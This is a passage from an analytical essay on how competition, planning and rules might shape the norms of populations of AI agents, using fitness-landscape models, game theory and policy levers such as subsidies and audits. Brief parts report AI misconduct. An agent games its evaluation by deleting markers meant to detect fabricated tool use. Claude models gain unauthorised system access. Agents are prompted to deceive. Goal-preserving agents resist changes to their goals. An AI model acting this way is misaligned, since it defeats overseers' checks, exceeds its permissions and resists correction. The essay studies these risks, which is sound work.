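Populations that start out different might also become alike because their models share training data, regardless of selection. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors was 0.77. Their biases on different topics also resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models had absorbed these biases from human writing.

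If every pair of n measurements has correlation r, together they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. That correlation is for forecasting errors, and the models' values may be more or less alike. Still, an experimenter who found the same norm in three companies' models might have little more than one independent result.

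Spiro's study lists 14 features of neural network design that different research groups invented between three and five times, such as attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Spiro compares this with convergent evolution in animals and attributes it to the shape of the fitness landscape. But researchers read each other's work, so some of these inventions may not have been independent, and Spiro accepts that the counts are upper limits. Like the lists of convergences in animals and plants, this one omits failures to converge. It also covers only abilities, not values.

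The study also collected 568 tests in which researchers removed a major component from a network. Performance fell in 68% of them and improved in 13%. Most changes to a well-adapted design do harm whether the landscape has one peak or many, so these results can't be used to infer the number of peaks.

A common model can affect an experiment even more directly when it writes all the mutations. Suppose that each time a model rewrites the prompts, it adds an instruction to be honest to 10% of those that lack one and removes it from 1% of those that have one. Even without selection, the share of honest prompts approaches 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, whatever the starting share. An observer could easily mistake this for market selection in favor of honesty.

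The Core War experiment used one model for every rewrite, so that model's habits might have caused the convergence. But Kumar and colleagues found that a warrior the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones, so the model probably knew little about winning strategies beforehand. If its habits had caused the convergence, the code would probably also have become more alike, and it didn't. Shared training is a more serious worry for norms such as politeness or honesty, which appear throughout the text that models learn from.

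### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines many different starting populations, identical selection, long runs and measurements of the agents' values. An experiment that did could use a market in which agents trade with each other and can sometimes cheat. A reasonable minimum would be ten starting populations, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% honest agents on each of two base models whose training data differ as much as possible. Ten copies of each population would give 100 runs, all with the same tasks, prices and replacement rules.

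Another 100 runs would use the same starting populations but remove agents at random, to show what rewriting does on its own. Several models should share the rewriting, in the same proportions for every start. Comparing starts on the same base model would be most informative, because a fixed base model influences every generation. Ideally, new agents would inherit changes to their parameters as well as their prompts, so that selection could act on more than a few paragraphs of instructions.

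The researchers would need to measure honesty outside the market, with tests that don't affect an agent's survival. The tests should include kinds of temptation the agents have never faced, because populations that are equally honest in the market could still differ outside it.

The experiment would need a lot of computation, mainly because the runs would be long. If each run lasted for 500 complete turnovers of 20 agents, with two replacements per round, it would take 5,000 rounds and 100,000 answers. All 200 runs would take 20 million answers, about 1,300 times as many as the arithmetic experiment. Populations of 20 are also rather small, because drift would hide fitness advantages of less than about 5%. Using 200 agents, with proportionally more replacements per round, would require another ten times as many answers.

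The analysis could follow the bacterial experiment with maltose and compare the differences between populations with different starting points to the differences between copies with the same starting point. Once the populations seem to have settled, the experimenters could disturb them by replacing a tenth of the agents with agents of the opposite kind. The three main views predict different results.

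| View | Honesty at the end of the runs | After replacing a tenth of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competition has one outcome | About the same from every start | Returns to the earlier level |
| Competition has several outcomes | A few distinct levels, which depend on the start | Usually returns to that population's own level |
| Competition does not act on honesty | Varies with the start, and copies drift apart | Stays near the new level, apart from drift |

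The disturbance matters because populations still slowly climbing the same hill can look as if they have settled on different peaks. Replacing a larger share of the agents (30% or 50%) would then show how far each basin extends.

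## Whether planning and self-modification free agents from their starting basin

The argument about starting conditions assumes that a population can't easily leave its basin. This assumption is reasonable when changes are small and undirected, because every intermediate type has to survive the competition. It is less obviously reasonable for AI systems that can plan ahead and rewrite themselves.

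### Jumping a valley

In the two-hill market, a contractor that checks two tenths of its work can't reach the higher peak at eight tenths by small changes. A designer who knows what customers will pay for reliable work can build a contractor that checks eight tenths from the start. The designer can also keep unfinished versions out of the market, so versions in the valley never have to compete.

Large changes alone are not enough, as Stuart Kauffman showed with what he called long jumps. A long jump changes many genes at once and lands on a type whose fitness is almost unrelated to the old one's, so the search is like drawing random numbers and keeping the highest. After n draws, the chance that the next n include a new highest is one half, because the best of all 2n is equally likely to be in either batch. Each improvement therefore tends to double the wait for the next one. On average,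 about 6.5 of the first thousand types in such a search beat every type before them, and about 13.4 of the first million do.

Knowing the landscape helps an agent much more than being able to change many traits at once. Suppose an agent has nine of the ten pairs of habits in the earlier example, such as lending and keeping records, and every pair is worth the same. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible types is fitter. An agent that redraws all twenty traits at random needs about a million tries to find it. An agent that changes two traits at a time has 190 options, one of which works. An agent that understands why lenders need records can make the right change on its first try.

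Most planners know their landscape only roughly. Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, simulated planners whose mental maps had far fewer dimensions than the real landscape. The planners used these maps to choose a region, then searched within it by trial and error. Even crude maps were a powerful guide early in the search.

In the two-hill market, for example, a planner whose map distinguishes only "little checking" from "much checking" would see an average fitness of 2.8 for types 0 to 4 and 4.2 for types 6 to 10. It would choose the second region, where small improvements would lead it to type 8 from any starting point. But an average can hide the best type. If types 0 to 4 had fitness values of 0, 1, 9, 1 and 0, their average would be only 2.2, and a planner deciding where to enter the market would miss the best type in it.

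Planners with the same map of the landscape choose the same region whatever type they start from. They may choose different regions if their maps differ, so the starting map can still affect the outcome even though the starting type no longer does. AI systems that learn from much the same text may well share a map, including its mistakes.

### Climbing faster

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion to their model of AI lineages that need human help, compare three ways of adapting to a changed environment. Each individual takes one of two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions produces offspring. If action a succeeds in a share p of generations and a share f of a lineage takes it, the lineage's growth rate, leaving out a constant, is

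p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f equals p. (A lineage that always takes the likelier action dies out the first time the other one succeeds.)

In the main example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has f = 0.6. The others have f = 0.4, which reduces their growth by about 8% per generation.

| Mechanism | How the population adapts | Generations until 1% of the lost growth remains |
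|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better lineage spreads, and nobody changes behaviour | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, and each generation passes on behaviour that is 10% closer to the new optimum | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, agents also try a variant that closes a random part of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | Agents try ten such variants and keep the best | 3.9 |

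Over the long run, Lamarckian adaptation is faster than Darwinian only if learning is effective enough, which in this example means closing more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. Each extra variant always speeds up adaptation, but by less than the one before. Even an unlimited number would not quite double the long-run rate from a single variant in this example. If trying variants uses resources, an agent that wants to limit its total resource use tries fewer of them on harder problems.

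The initial share of well-adapted individuals makes a large difference only in the Darwinian case, where each tenfold reduction adds about 28 generations. Populations that learn can adapt even if nobody starts with the right behaviour.

Lo and Zhao measure how fast agents climb a hill, not whether they can leave it for another. The growth formula has a single peak, so no population in the model is ever in the wrong basin, and they assume that every variant moves towards that peak. In the two-hill market, a faster climber that starts at 4 still reaches the lower peak, but sooner.

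Their result on faulty evaluation is more relevant to whether the starting point's influence persists. Suppose the evaluator that compares variants puts the optimum at 0.55 when it is really 0.6. The searching lineage then settles at 0.55, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Natural selection can still correct the mistake, because a lineage at 0.6 grows about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, that lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator put the optimum at 0.5, it would need only about 460, so smaller errors last longer.

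The evaluator that agents begin with is therefore a starting condition too, and capable search makes it more important. Lo and Zhao cite an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect fabricated tool use. Selection would work against such a trick only if it made the agent less fit. An evaluator that wrongly rewards flattery could make flattery persist across a whole population if flattery has no effect on growth.

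### When no agent can leave alone

An agent can cross a valley between its own traits by itself, but crossing the threshold between two norms requires others to move too. In an all-B population, an agent that switches to norm A alone earns nothing, even though everyone would earn 3 instead of 2 if they all switched. Even perfect knowledge of the landscape therefore gives it no reason to switch unless it expects others to switch too.

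Krugman (1991), in *History versus Expectations*, asked when such expectations can override the starting point. Workers in his model choose between an industry with a fixed wage and one whose wage rises with the number of people in it. If they look only at current wages, the starting numbers decide which industry everyone ends up in. But changing industry is costly, so workers also care about future wages, and those depend on where everyone else goes. Expectations can decide the outcome only if

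r² < 4βγ,

where r is the interest rate, β is the strength of the benefit from joining others, and γ is the speed at which workers can move. In the numerical example in Krugman's 1989 working paper, r is 0.1 and β is 1. If γ is below 0.0025, the start always decides. Above that figure there is a range of starting points from which the economy can go either way, depending on what people expect, and for a large enough γ the range covers every start.

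Krugman's condition suggests that the starting point would matter less among patient agents that can switch quickly, as AI systems probably can. But where the starting point doesn't decide the outcome, expectations can also move a population from the better outcome to the worse one.

Matsui and Matsuyama (1991), in *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection*, which a journal published in 1995, found a limit on this. Their agents plan rationally but have to keep an action for a while after choosing it. Friction, θ, is the discount rate multiplied by the average length of this commitment. Suppose everyone starts on B and each agent switches to A at its first opportunity. By the payoff formula in Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2008), *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics*, an early switcher can expect A's share to average

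1 / (2 + θ)

over its commitment, with later periods counting for less. A is worthwhile if this is above 0.4, so the expectation fulfils itself when θ is below 0.5. Agents that commit for a month on average and discount the future at 5% a year have a θ of about 0.004. The first to switch would earn about 1.5 on average, compared with 1.0 if they stayed on B.

Agents with little friction can move from all-B to all-A, but the reverse move can't happen. If everyone starts on A and expects a switch to B, A's share still averages at least half over the commitment, so A remains the better choice.

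Foresight can also lead agents to a worse norm. In the earlier example of credit and payment in advance, credit is better for everyone once established, but an agent gains by choosing it only if more than two thirds of the others use it. An agent that switches to credit early can expect an average share of at most one half, even if it believes everyone else will follow, so foresight can't move the population from payment in advance to credit. It can move the population from credit to payment in advance whenever θ is below 1. In both examples, foresight favours the norm that does better against an even mix, which is also the norm that rare random mistakes favour.

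Agents don't have to use the exit, either. If everyone on B expects everyone else to stay, they all stay. Iijima and Oyama (2025), in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, proved that this second possibility disappears if the population is large, agents are patient, and they observe each other's choices with a little noise. Every start then leads to the norm that does better against an even mix. Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001), in *Fast Equilibrium Selection*, reached a similar result using small random changes in payoffs instead of noisy observation. They also found that the start can matter again if players are impatient.

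Adserà and Ray's reply to Krugman, *History and Coordination Failure* (1998), limits all this considerably. They assume that the benefits of other people's moves arrive after a delay, however short. Someone who expects a region to become attractive then does better by waiting until it has, and if everyone waits, it never does. The starting point therefore decides the outcome, however farsighted people are, unless moving later costs more. Adserà and Ray note that the first settlers in the American West may have paid far more to get there than those who later came by train, in which case the cost of moving gave them no reason to go early.

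This objection seems stronger for software than for people. An AI agent that can change its norm in a second loses almost nothing by waiting to see what others do, and it would probably need some time to find out who has switched. The agents in Matsui and Matsuyama's model go first because they get only occasional chances to choose. Fast switching gives expectations more influence in Krugman's model, but it also reduces what agents lose by waiting, so it is hard to say in general whether it would free a population from a poor norm. Agents that could bind themselves to switch together would avoid the problem.

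### Programs that read each other's code

AI agents may be able to do something close to this, because one program can read another before dealing with it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. Two players who submit this program both cooperate, even if they meet only once. Neither gains by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then cheat.

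The same trick removes the threshold between the two norms. Suppose a few agents in an all-B population run a program that uses A with exact copies of itself and B with everyone else. They earn 3 from each other and 2 from the rest, while the ordinary B agents earn 2 from everyone, so the new program spreads from any starting share.

But exact copying creates thresholds of its own. Suppose two versions of Tennenholtz's program differ by a single character. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, each earns 3 against its own version and 1 against the other, so whichever is more common at the start takes over. A hundred versions would give a hundred stable outcomes, all equally cooperative. This is harmless if the versions differ only in a character, but less so if each also carries its developer's values.

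Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as it would get if the others did their best to punish it. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games but applies to a single meeting. In one such equilibrium, one player always cooperates and gets 1.8 on average, while the other cheats 40% of the time and gets 3.8. The cooperator accepts this because any other program would leave it with at most 1. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) adds that programs that simulate each other can't reach all of these outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

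*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that letting players read each other's code doesn't remove the old equilibria. If two players both submit programs that always cheat, neither gains by changing alone. The paper also studies programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate, so they don't need identical code. Earlier work had shown that two such programs cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though the reasoning seems circular because each has to prove something about the other's search for a proof.

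More equilibria don't necessarily give the starting point more influence. Always cheating is still an equilibrium, but a population of cheats can't keep out Tennenholtz's program, which earns 1 against cheats, the same as they earn against each other, and 3 against its copies. Tit-for-tat needed a starting share of about 6% to spread in the ten-round game, while this program needs no minimum share. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, selection by the replicator equation produced more cooperation when programs could learn more about each other.

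Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers then fed the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over from every starting mix.

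Code reading may not have produced the two outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, because repeated play can also produce them. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The reading was also fallible. In a separate test with 239 strategies, the best model correctly predicted 88% of the time whether a program would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. Current models would probably be more accurate, which would bring real markets closer to the theory.

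### Goals that judge their replacements

The agents discussed so far have wanted to reach the better outcome. But an agent that can rewrite its own goals has to use its current goals to decide whether to change them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving systems would therefore usually protect their goals. In his example, someone changes an agent that loves books into one that enjoys burning them. That future is terrible by the agent's current standards, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

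Suppose an agent wants to fund hospitals and could become 50% richer by turning into an agent that wants only to grow. It knows how to reach this higher peak but refuses, because its richer successor would fund no hospitals. The starting goal lasts because the agent has foresight, whereas a lineage that changed blindly might have reached the higher peak by chance.

This protection has gaps. The agent would accept a rewrite that makes it 50% richer but cuts the share it spends on hospitals by a tenth, because hospital funding would still rise by 35%. After ten such rewrites, only 35% of its spending would go to hospitals. Accepting them all would have been right by its original standard, since total hospital funding kept rising. Omohundro also allowed that an agent might change its goals to make a threat credible. Similarly, an agent whose code others can read might adopt honest goals because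 nobody will trade with it otherwise.

An agent must also be able to recognise a change in its goals. If it tests its successors only on task performance, it could replace its goals without noticing, much as the searching lineage with the faulty evaluator settled in the wrong place. The argument fits an agent that has clear goals and understands its own workings well better than one whose goals are vague or inconsistent.

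Competition is the more serious difficulty. If a change of goals brings even a 1% advantage per generation, the few agents that accept it will eventually outnumber those that refuse. Refusal preserves a population's starting goals only if the change brings no lasting advantage, if the agents that refuse can keep out those that accept, or if someone stops the competition, as in the lock-in scenarios. But refusal also reduces how many agents ever change their goals. In Harris's tree of designs, for example, a program that never designs a successor with different goals leaves no such successors for selection to favour.

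### Which barriers foresight removes

Whether planning frees agents from their starting basin depends on what keeps them there.

| Barrier | Effect of foresight | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A valley between combinations of an agent's own traits | Removes it | The agent's map is good enough to show the other side |
| A threshold for a shared norm | Often leaves it | Agents can't count on each other to switch, or gain by waiting |
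| The same threshold when agents can read each other's code | Can remove it | Agents that favour the better norm can recognise each other |
| Distrust between programs that cooperate only with their own kind | Creates it | Programs test for identical code instead of similar behaviour |
| An inherited evaluator that rewards the wrong thing | Creates it, or makes it matter more | The error costs too little growth for selection to correct it |
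| Present goals that reject different goals | Creates it | Rivals that accept such changes gain no lasting advantage |

Foresight most reliably removes the barriers between different methods of doing the same thing. A capable agent can adopt record-keeping, a better way of checking work or a rival's whole business plan without giving up anything it values. Planning is less effective at changing shared norms, which one agent can't change alone, or goals and standards of evaluation, which the agent would use to judge the change. Planning may therefore erase most traces of how the first AI systems worked while leaving much more of what they valued and expected of each other.

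## Choosing the starting point or changing the rules of competition

People who want AI systems to follow a particular norm can give it to enough of them before competition begins, or they can change what competition rewards. *Searching, Shaping, and the Quest for Superior Performance* (Gavetti, Helfat and Marengo, 2017) draws a similar distinction for firms. A firm is searching when it looks for a better position under the existing payoffs, and shaping when it changes the payoffs for every firm in the market. Apple shaped the phone market with the iPhone in 2007. Customers began to want different things from a phone, and the strengths of Nokia and Motorola quickly lost their value.

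A developer chooses a position on the landscape when it trains its agents to refund failed deliveries, whereas a government that pays agents for giving refunds changes the landscape.

### When a subsidy can end

In the example of the two norms, suppose a government pays a subsidy of s per period to every agent that refunds failed deliveries (norm A) instead of redoing the job (norm B). If x is A's share of the population, A now grows when

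3x + s > 2(1 − x), that is, x > (2 − s)/5.

A subsidy of 1 lowers the threshold from 40% to 20%, which helps A as much as raising its starting share by 20 percentage points. Developers who can get only a quarter of agents to start on A would succeed with this subsidy but fail without it. A subsidy of 2 lowers the threshold to zero and eliminates B's basin, so A will spread from even a handful of agents. The subsidy can end once A's share passes 40%, because A then earns more than B without it.

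The table shows what this would cost if A started at 1%. It uses the replicator equation and sets the length of a period so that when A earns 1 more than B, the ratio of A to B agents rises by a factor of about 2.7 per period.

| Subsidy to each A agent per period | Periods until A reaches 40% | Total spending per agent in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 11.1 | 1.29 |
| 2.5 | 4.7 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.67 |

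The largest subsidy is the cheapest overall because it ends soonest. An all-A population earns 1 more per agent per period than an all-B one, so the extra earnings soon cover the cost of even the slowest programme. If copying were ten times slower, each programme would take ten times as long and cost ten times as much.

Suppose that B grows 5% faster than A per generation, whatever their shares of the population. There is no threshold to pass, so the subsidy has to outweigh B's advantage for as long as anyone wants A to survive. If it ends when A has 99.9% of the population, B reaches half the population after about 142 generations. A longer subsidy would only delay this unless B died out and nobody reinvented it. Lo and Zhao's aligned lineage was in A's position once human control ended.

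If neither norm has an advantage, even a brief subsidy has a lasting effect. Raising norm A's growth by 5% for 50 generations multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 11.5. This turns an even split into 92% and 8%, and selection does not reverse the change after the subsidy ends. The same features of the landscape therefore determine both whether the starting point matters and how long a rule has to stay in force.

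### Using one set of rules to choose the start for the next

A temporary rule can also move a population to a peak it couldn't have reached under the permanent rules. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015) reports a case in Avida, a virtual world where small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs can earn extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers. One ancestor could perform both the simple operation AND and the more complex EQU, and every instruction it needed for AND was also used for EQU.

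The researchers founded 200 populations from this ancestor and rewarded EQU in all of them. In half they ignored AND, and in the other half they took processor time away from programs that performed it. After an average of about 2,800 generations, programs in the penalised populations performed EQU a mean of 343 times per life cycle, compared with 261 in the others. Programs moved from the penalised populations to the world without the penalty were fitter on average than those that had evolved there.

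The penalty had opened a path across a valley. Of the penalised populations, 47 lost the ability to perform AND, compared with one of the others. The researchers could measure the effect of the step that caused this loss in 46 of the 47. The step was beneficial under the penalty in all 46 cases, but in 32 of them it would have been harmful without the penalty. The contractors in the two-hill market crossed their valley in the same way when demand for cheap drafts collapsed for a few years.

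This success was partly luck, since the researchers had not designed the penalty to improve EQU, and penalising a different operation, OR, brought no such gain in either of the two ancestors they tested. More than half of the populations kept AND despite the penalty, probably because losing it without damaging EQU often took two mutations at once.

In *Steering Evolution with Sequential Therapy to Prevent the Emergence of Bacterial Antibiotic Resistance*, Nichol, Jeavons and colleagues (2015) worked out how doctors might guide bacterial evolution by giving antibiotics in sequence. They used growth rates that another team had measured for *E. coli* with every combination of four mutations under 15 antibiotics. Each antibiotic gives these 16 types a different fitness landscape. In the model, bacteria climb to a peak under one drug, and that peak is their starting point under the next.

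With ampicillin alone and a random start, the bacteria reach the most resistant type 62% of the time. The landscape for ampicillin combined with sulbactam has a single peak at that same type, so giving this combination first makes resistance to ampicillin certain. But if doctors follow the combination with a third drug, cefprozil, the bacteria move to the lowest of ampicillin's three peaks. They then stay there under ampicillin, and the most resistant type never evolves. No earlier treatment can keep the bacteria from reaching that type under the combination with sulbactam, because its landscape has only one peak.

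Changing the rules without knowing the landscape is risky. In the same calculations, leaving aside the drug with one peak, 70% of possible sequences of three earlier drugs made high resistance to the final drug more likely, and about 30% made it less likely. The method also assumes that each drug continues until the bacteria reach a peak, and Nichol and colleagues did not test it on live bacteria. A related treatment has been tested in the laboratory. In *Sequential Phage Delivery Can Outperform Cocktails by Delaying Cross-Resistance Evolution*, giving bacteria two kinds of virus one after the other sometimes worked better than giving both together, though it is still unclear how general this is.

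AI regulators have no measured landscape of this kind. They would also face a harder problem than doctors do in the model, because the value of a norm changes as it spreads.

### Setting the first values

AI companies already try to choose the starting point. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that explains how they should act and why. It is uncertain whether such training sets the starting point accurately. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch faults by reading what they write.

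Poor generalisation could put a population in the wrong basin even if most developers tried to instil the right norm. Suppose developers with 60% of the market train their agents to use norm A, but the agents do so in only 60% of real situations and use B in the rest. A random partner then uses A only 36% of the time, below the 40% threshold, so B takes over. If the agents used A in 70% of situations, the figure would be 42% and A would win.

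Some direct evidence of such gaps comes from 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, for which Anthropic had switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

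Developers seem to be better at correcting faults they can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is a good reason to expect that developers will be able to choose starting values more precisely, at least for faults that have a benchmark. There may be no benchmark for a norm that matters only when many agents compete.

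A test on one system can also miss what happens when others respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI booking services that make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, which leaves tables empty and hundreds of people unable to dine, although every system did its job. Releasing a powerful AI system changes what everyone else gains from each action. A developer with a large enough market share therefore shapes the fitness landscape whenever it chooses a starting point, even if it doesn't intend to.

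### Changing what competition rewards

Changing the rules has the advantage of affecting every competitor, including those whose developers don't care about values. Prices alone can have a strong effect. In the simulated markets, they drove rewritten copies of one prompt towards either accuracy or silence.

**Audits.** In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White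 House has also considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

An audit changes fitness only if a bad result is penalized. If an agent gains 3 by cheating and an auditor catches 10% of cheats, the penalty has to exceed 30 for honesty to be the better strategy. Under a voluntary accord, the only penalty may be lost business, and customers have to see the audit results before they can respond to them.

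**Capability limits.** If developers agree not to build systems above a certain ability, each can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Suppose two developers face the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. A developer that breaks the limit earns 5 a round until its rival notices and follows, and 1 a round after that. Its expected total is 30 if both keep to the limit and 50 − 40 × 0.9^d if it breaks the limit, where d is the number of rounds before the rival notices. The total from breaking the limit is 28.7 for six rounds and 30.9 for seven, so the agreement holds only if the developers can detect a breach within six rounds. Audits could therefore be more useful in support of limits than on their own.

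Courts can hold developers liable for the harm their systems cause. Suppose skipping safety tests saves a developer $2 million but causes $5 million in expected harm. If victims recover 30% of their losses, the developer expects to pay $1.5 million, so skipping the tests is still profitable. Testing becomes cheaper only when victims recover more than 40%. Liability is weakest against rare disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

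**Market design.** A market's organisers could also change what buyers know about the AI systems on sale. In Ely and Szentes (2024), *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, firms buy machines whose software decides how much of their output goes into consumer goods and how much into new machines with the same software. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, machines that make too many copies of themselves sell at low prices. Firms then use fewer of them and they die out. But if buyers' information about performance is noisy, however slightly, the only stable outcome is that machines produce only machines and people have nothing to consume.

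A small change in the software is very hard to detect. Suppose a machine that diverts an extra fraction d of its output to copying multiplies faster by d per generation, while lower prices slow it by 100d². At d = 0.1, the price effect is ten times as large as the advantage, and the machine disappears. At d = 0.001, it is a tenth as large, so the machine spreads and the next small change can build on it. Better monitoring might raise the price effect to 10,000d², but changes smaller than 0.0001 would still spread.

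The theorem treats all imperfect monitoring alike, which seems too pessimistic in practice. An advantage of 0.01% per generation takes about 69,000 generations to raise a type from 0.1% to half the population, and in a market with fewer than about 10,000 independently varying systems, random drift would largely outweigh this advantage. Better transparency could therefore delay the bad outcome for a very long time, even if it never rules that outcome out.

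| Lever | Who can use it | How long it has to last | If it lapses | If people misjudged the landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the first values | Developers with a large combined share | Until the norm is past its threshold, if it has one | Developers may retrain systems for profit | The values disappear, or the population starts just below the threshold |
| Audits | Governments and large customers | As long as undetected cheating pays | Cheating returns, unless honesty now pays by itself | Systems improve only on what auditors check |
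| Capability limits | All leading developers, or governments able to inspect them | As long as exceeding the limit brings an advantage | The best-prepared developer takes the lead | Progress slows, but competition favours the same norms as before |
| Liability | Legislatures and courts | As long as carelessness is otherwise cheaper | Careful developers lose ground | Developers prevent only the harms that victims can prove |
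| Market design | Governments and marketplace operators | Permanently, unless a norm can pass a threshold | The old prices return, and with them the old selection | The market may settle on a norm that is hard to leave |

### Acting without knowing the number of outcomes

Nobody knows which kind of competition AI systems will face, so a sensible choice between changing the starting point and changing the rules has to allow for several possibilities. Suppose that 30% of agents use norm A at first. B's payoff might be 0.5 higher than A's whatever the mix of norms, the two norms might have the payoffs used so far, or neither might have any advantage. The table gives A's long-run share in each case, ignoring drift.

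| Action | B is better at every mix | A needs more than 40% | Neither has an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Raise A's starting share to 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Pay A agents 1 for one period | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| Pay A agents 1 permanently | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| To undo the choice of A later | End any subsidy | Pay B agents more than 3 until A falls below 40% | Pay B agents any amount for long enough |

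If someone gives the three cases probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, A's expected share is 3% with no action, about 45% with either the better start or the brief subsidy, and 100% with the permanent subsidy. But if the subsidy meant to be permanent ends after A has almost taken over, the expected share is only about 50%, so almost all of its advantage over the other two options depends on people continuing to pay.

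The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because brief interventions have lasting effects in a market with a threshold, even when they are mistaken. People may discover that A was the wrong norm, for example because agents that give refunds to each other treat human customers worse. If B is better at every mix, the population returns to B once the subsidy stops. In the market with a threshold, a subsidy of 2 was enough to move the population from B to A, but moving it back takes a subsidy of more than 3, because every A agent now has partners who also use A.

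Rule-makers could learn which case applies by withdrawing the subsidy in one fairly isolated market where A has reached, say, 90%. If there is a threshold, A agents will earn 2.5 more than B agents and their share will keep rising. If B is better at every mix, A's share will start to fall, and they can resume the subsidy before much is lost. If the share doesn't move, neither norm has an advantage. The market has to be isolated because agents that trade mostly with subsidised outsiders would stay on A regardless.

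It is therefore reasonable to begin with both a carefully chosen starting point and a subsidy. A good start lowers the subsidy needed, and the subsidy compensates for a start that falls short. Neither commits anyone to paying permanently before there is evidence that this is necessary.

### Competition among rule-makers

One objection is that governments and companies compete with each other too. If a country gives up one percentage point of annual growth to maintain a rule, its economy will be half the size of an otherwise equal rival's after about 69 years. If countries without the rule gain influence at its expense, selection among rule-makers will remove the rule, just as selection among AI systems would have removed the norm.

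When competition has a single bad outcome, the only rules that work are costly and permanent, and the objection to them is strong. It is much weaker against a temporary subsidy for a norm that makes its users better off. The subsidy's cost is limited, and after it ends the country's agents earn 3 each while its rivals' agents may still earn 2.

Large markets also have some protection. Suppose an audit costs a developer 4, and the developer could earn 100 by selling to the whole world. Any country or group of buyers that accounts for more than 4% of those earnings can insist on audits, and the developer will still earn more by selling there than by leaving. Rivals from countries with no such rule face the same choice between accepting an audit and giving up that market.

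When there are many rule-makers, their changes can cancel out the advantage of making the rules. Gavetti and colleagues simulated markets of 40 firms in which half could only search the landscape, while the other half could also change the shared payoffs whenever this raised their own fitness. On moderately rugged landscapes, the firms that could change the payoffs kept an advantage over 1,000 periods, partly because their changes lowered the peaks other firms occupied. But when each change altered a large part of the landscape, the result was what the researchers call overshaping: firms changed the payoffs so often that no firm could hold on to a good position, and in the long run the rule-changers did no better than the rest.

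Overshaping could defeat even a temporary subsidy. With a payment of 2.5, norm A needs 4.7 periods to rise from 1% to 40%. If a rival company or a new government cancels the payment after three periods, A has reached only about 6% and dies out. Those with the most to lose from a rule may also help write it. For example, the White House agreed the December and January audit deadlines with the six companies that the auditors will examine.

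A single authority above all the competitors would remove this rivalry, but only by ending competition among rule-makers, and it could lock in its own mistakes. Without such an authority, a rule that has to last only until a norm passes its threshold needs far less agreement than a permanent one. Its supporters have to stay in charge for a few periods, while supporters of a permanent rule have to win every later contest over whether to keep it.
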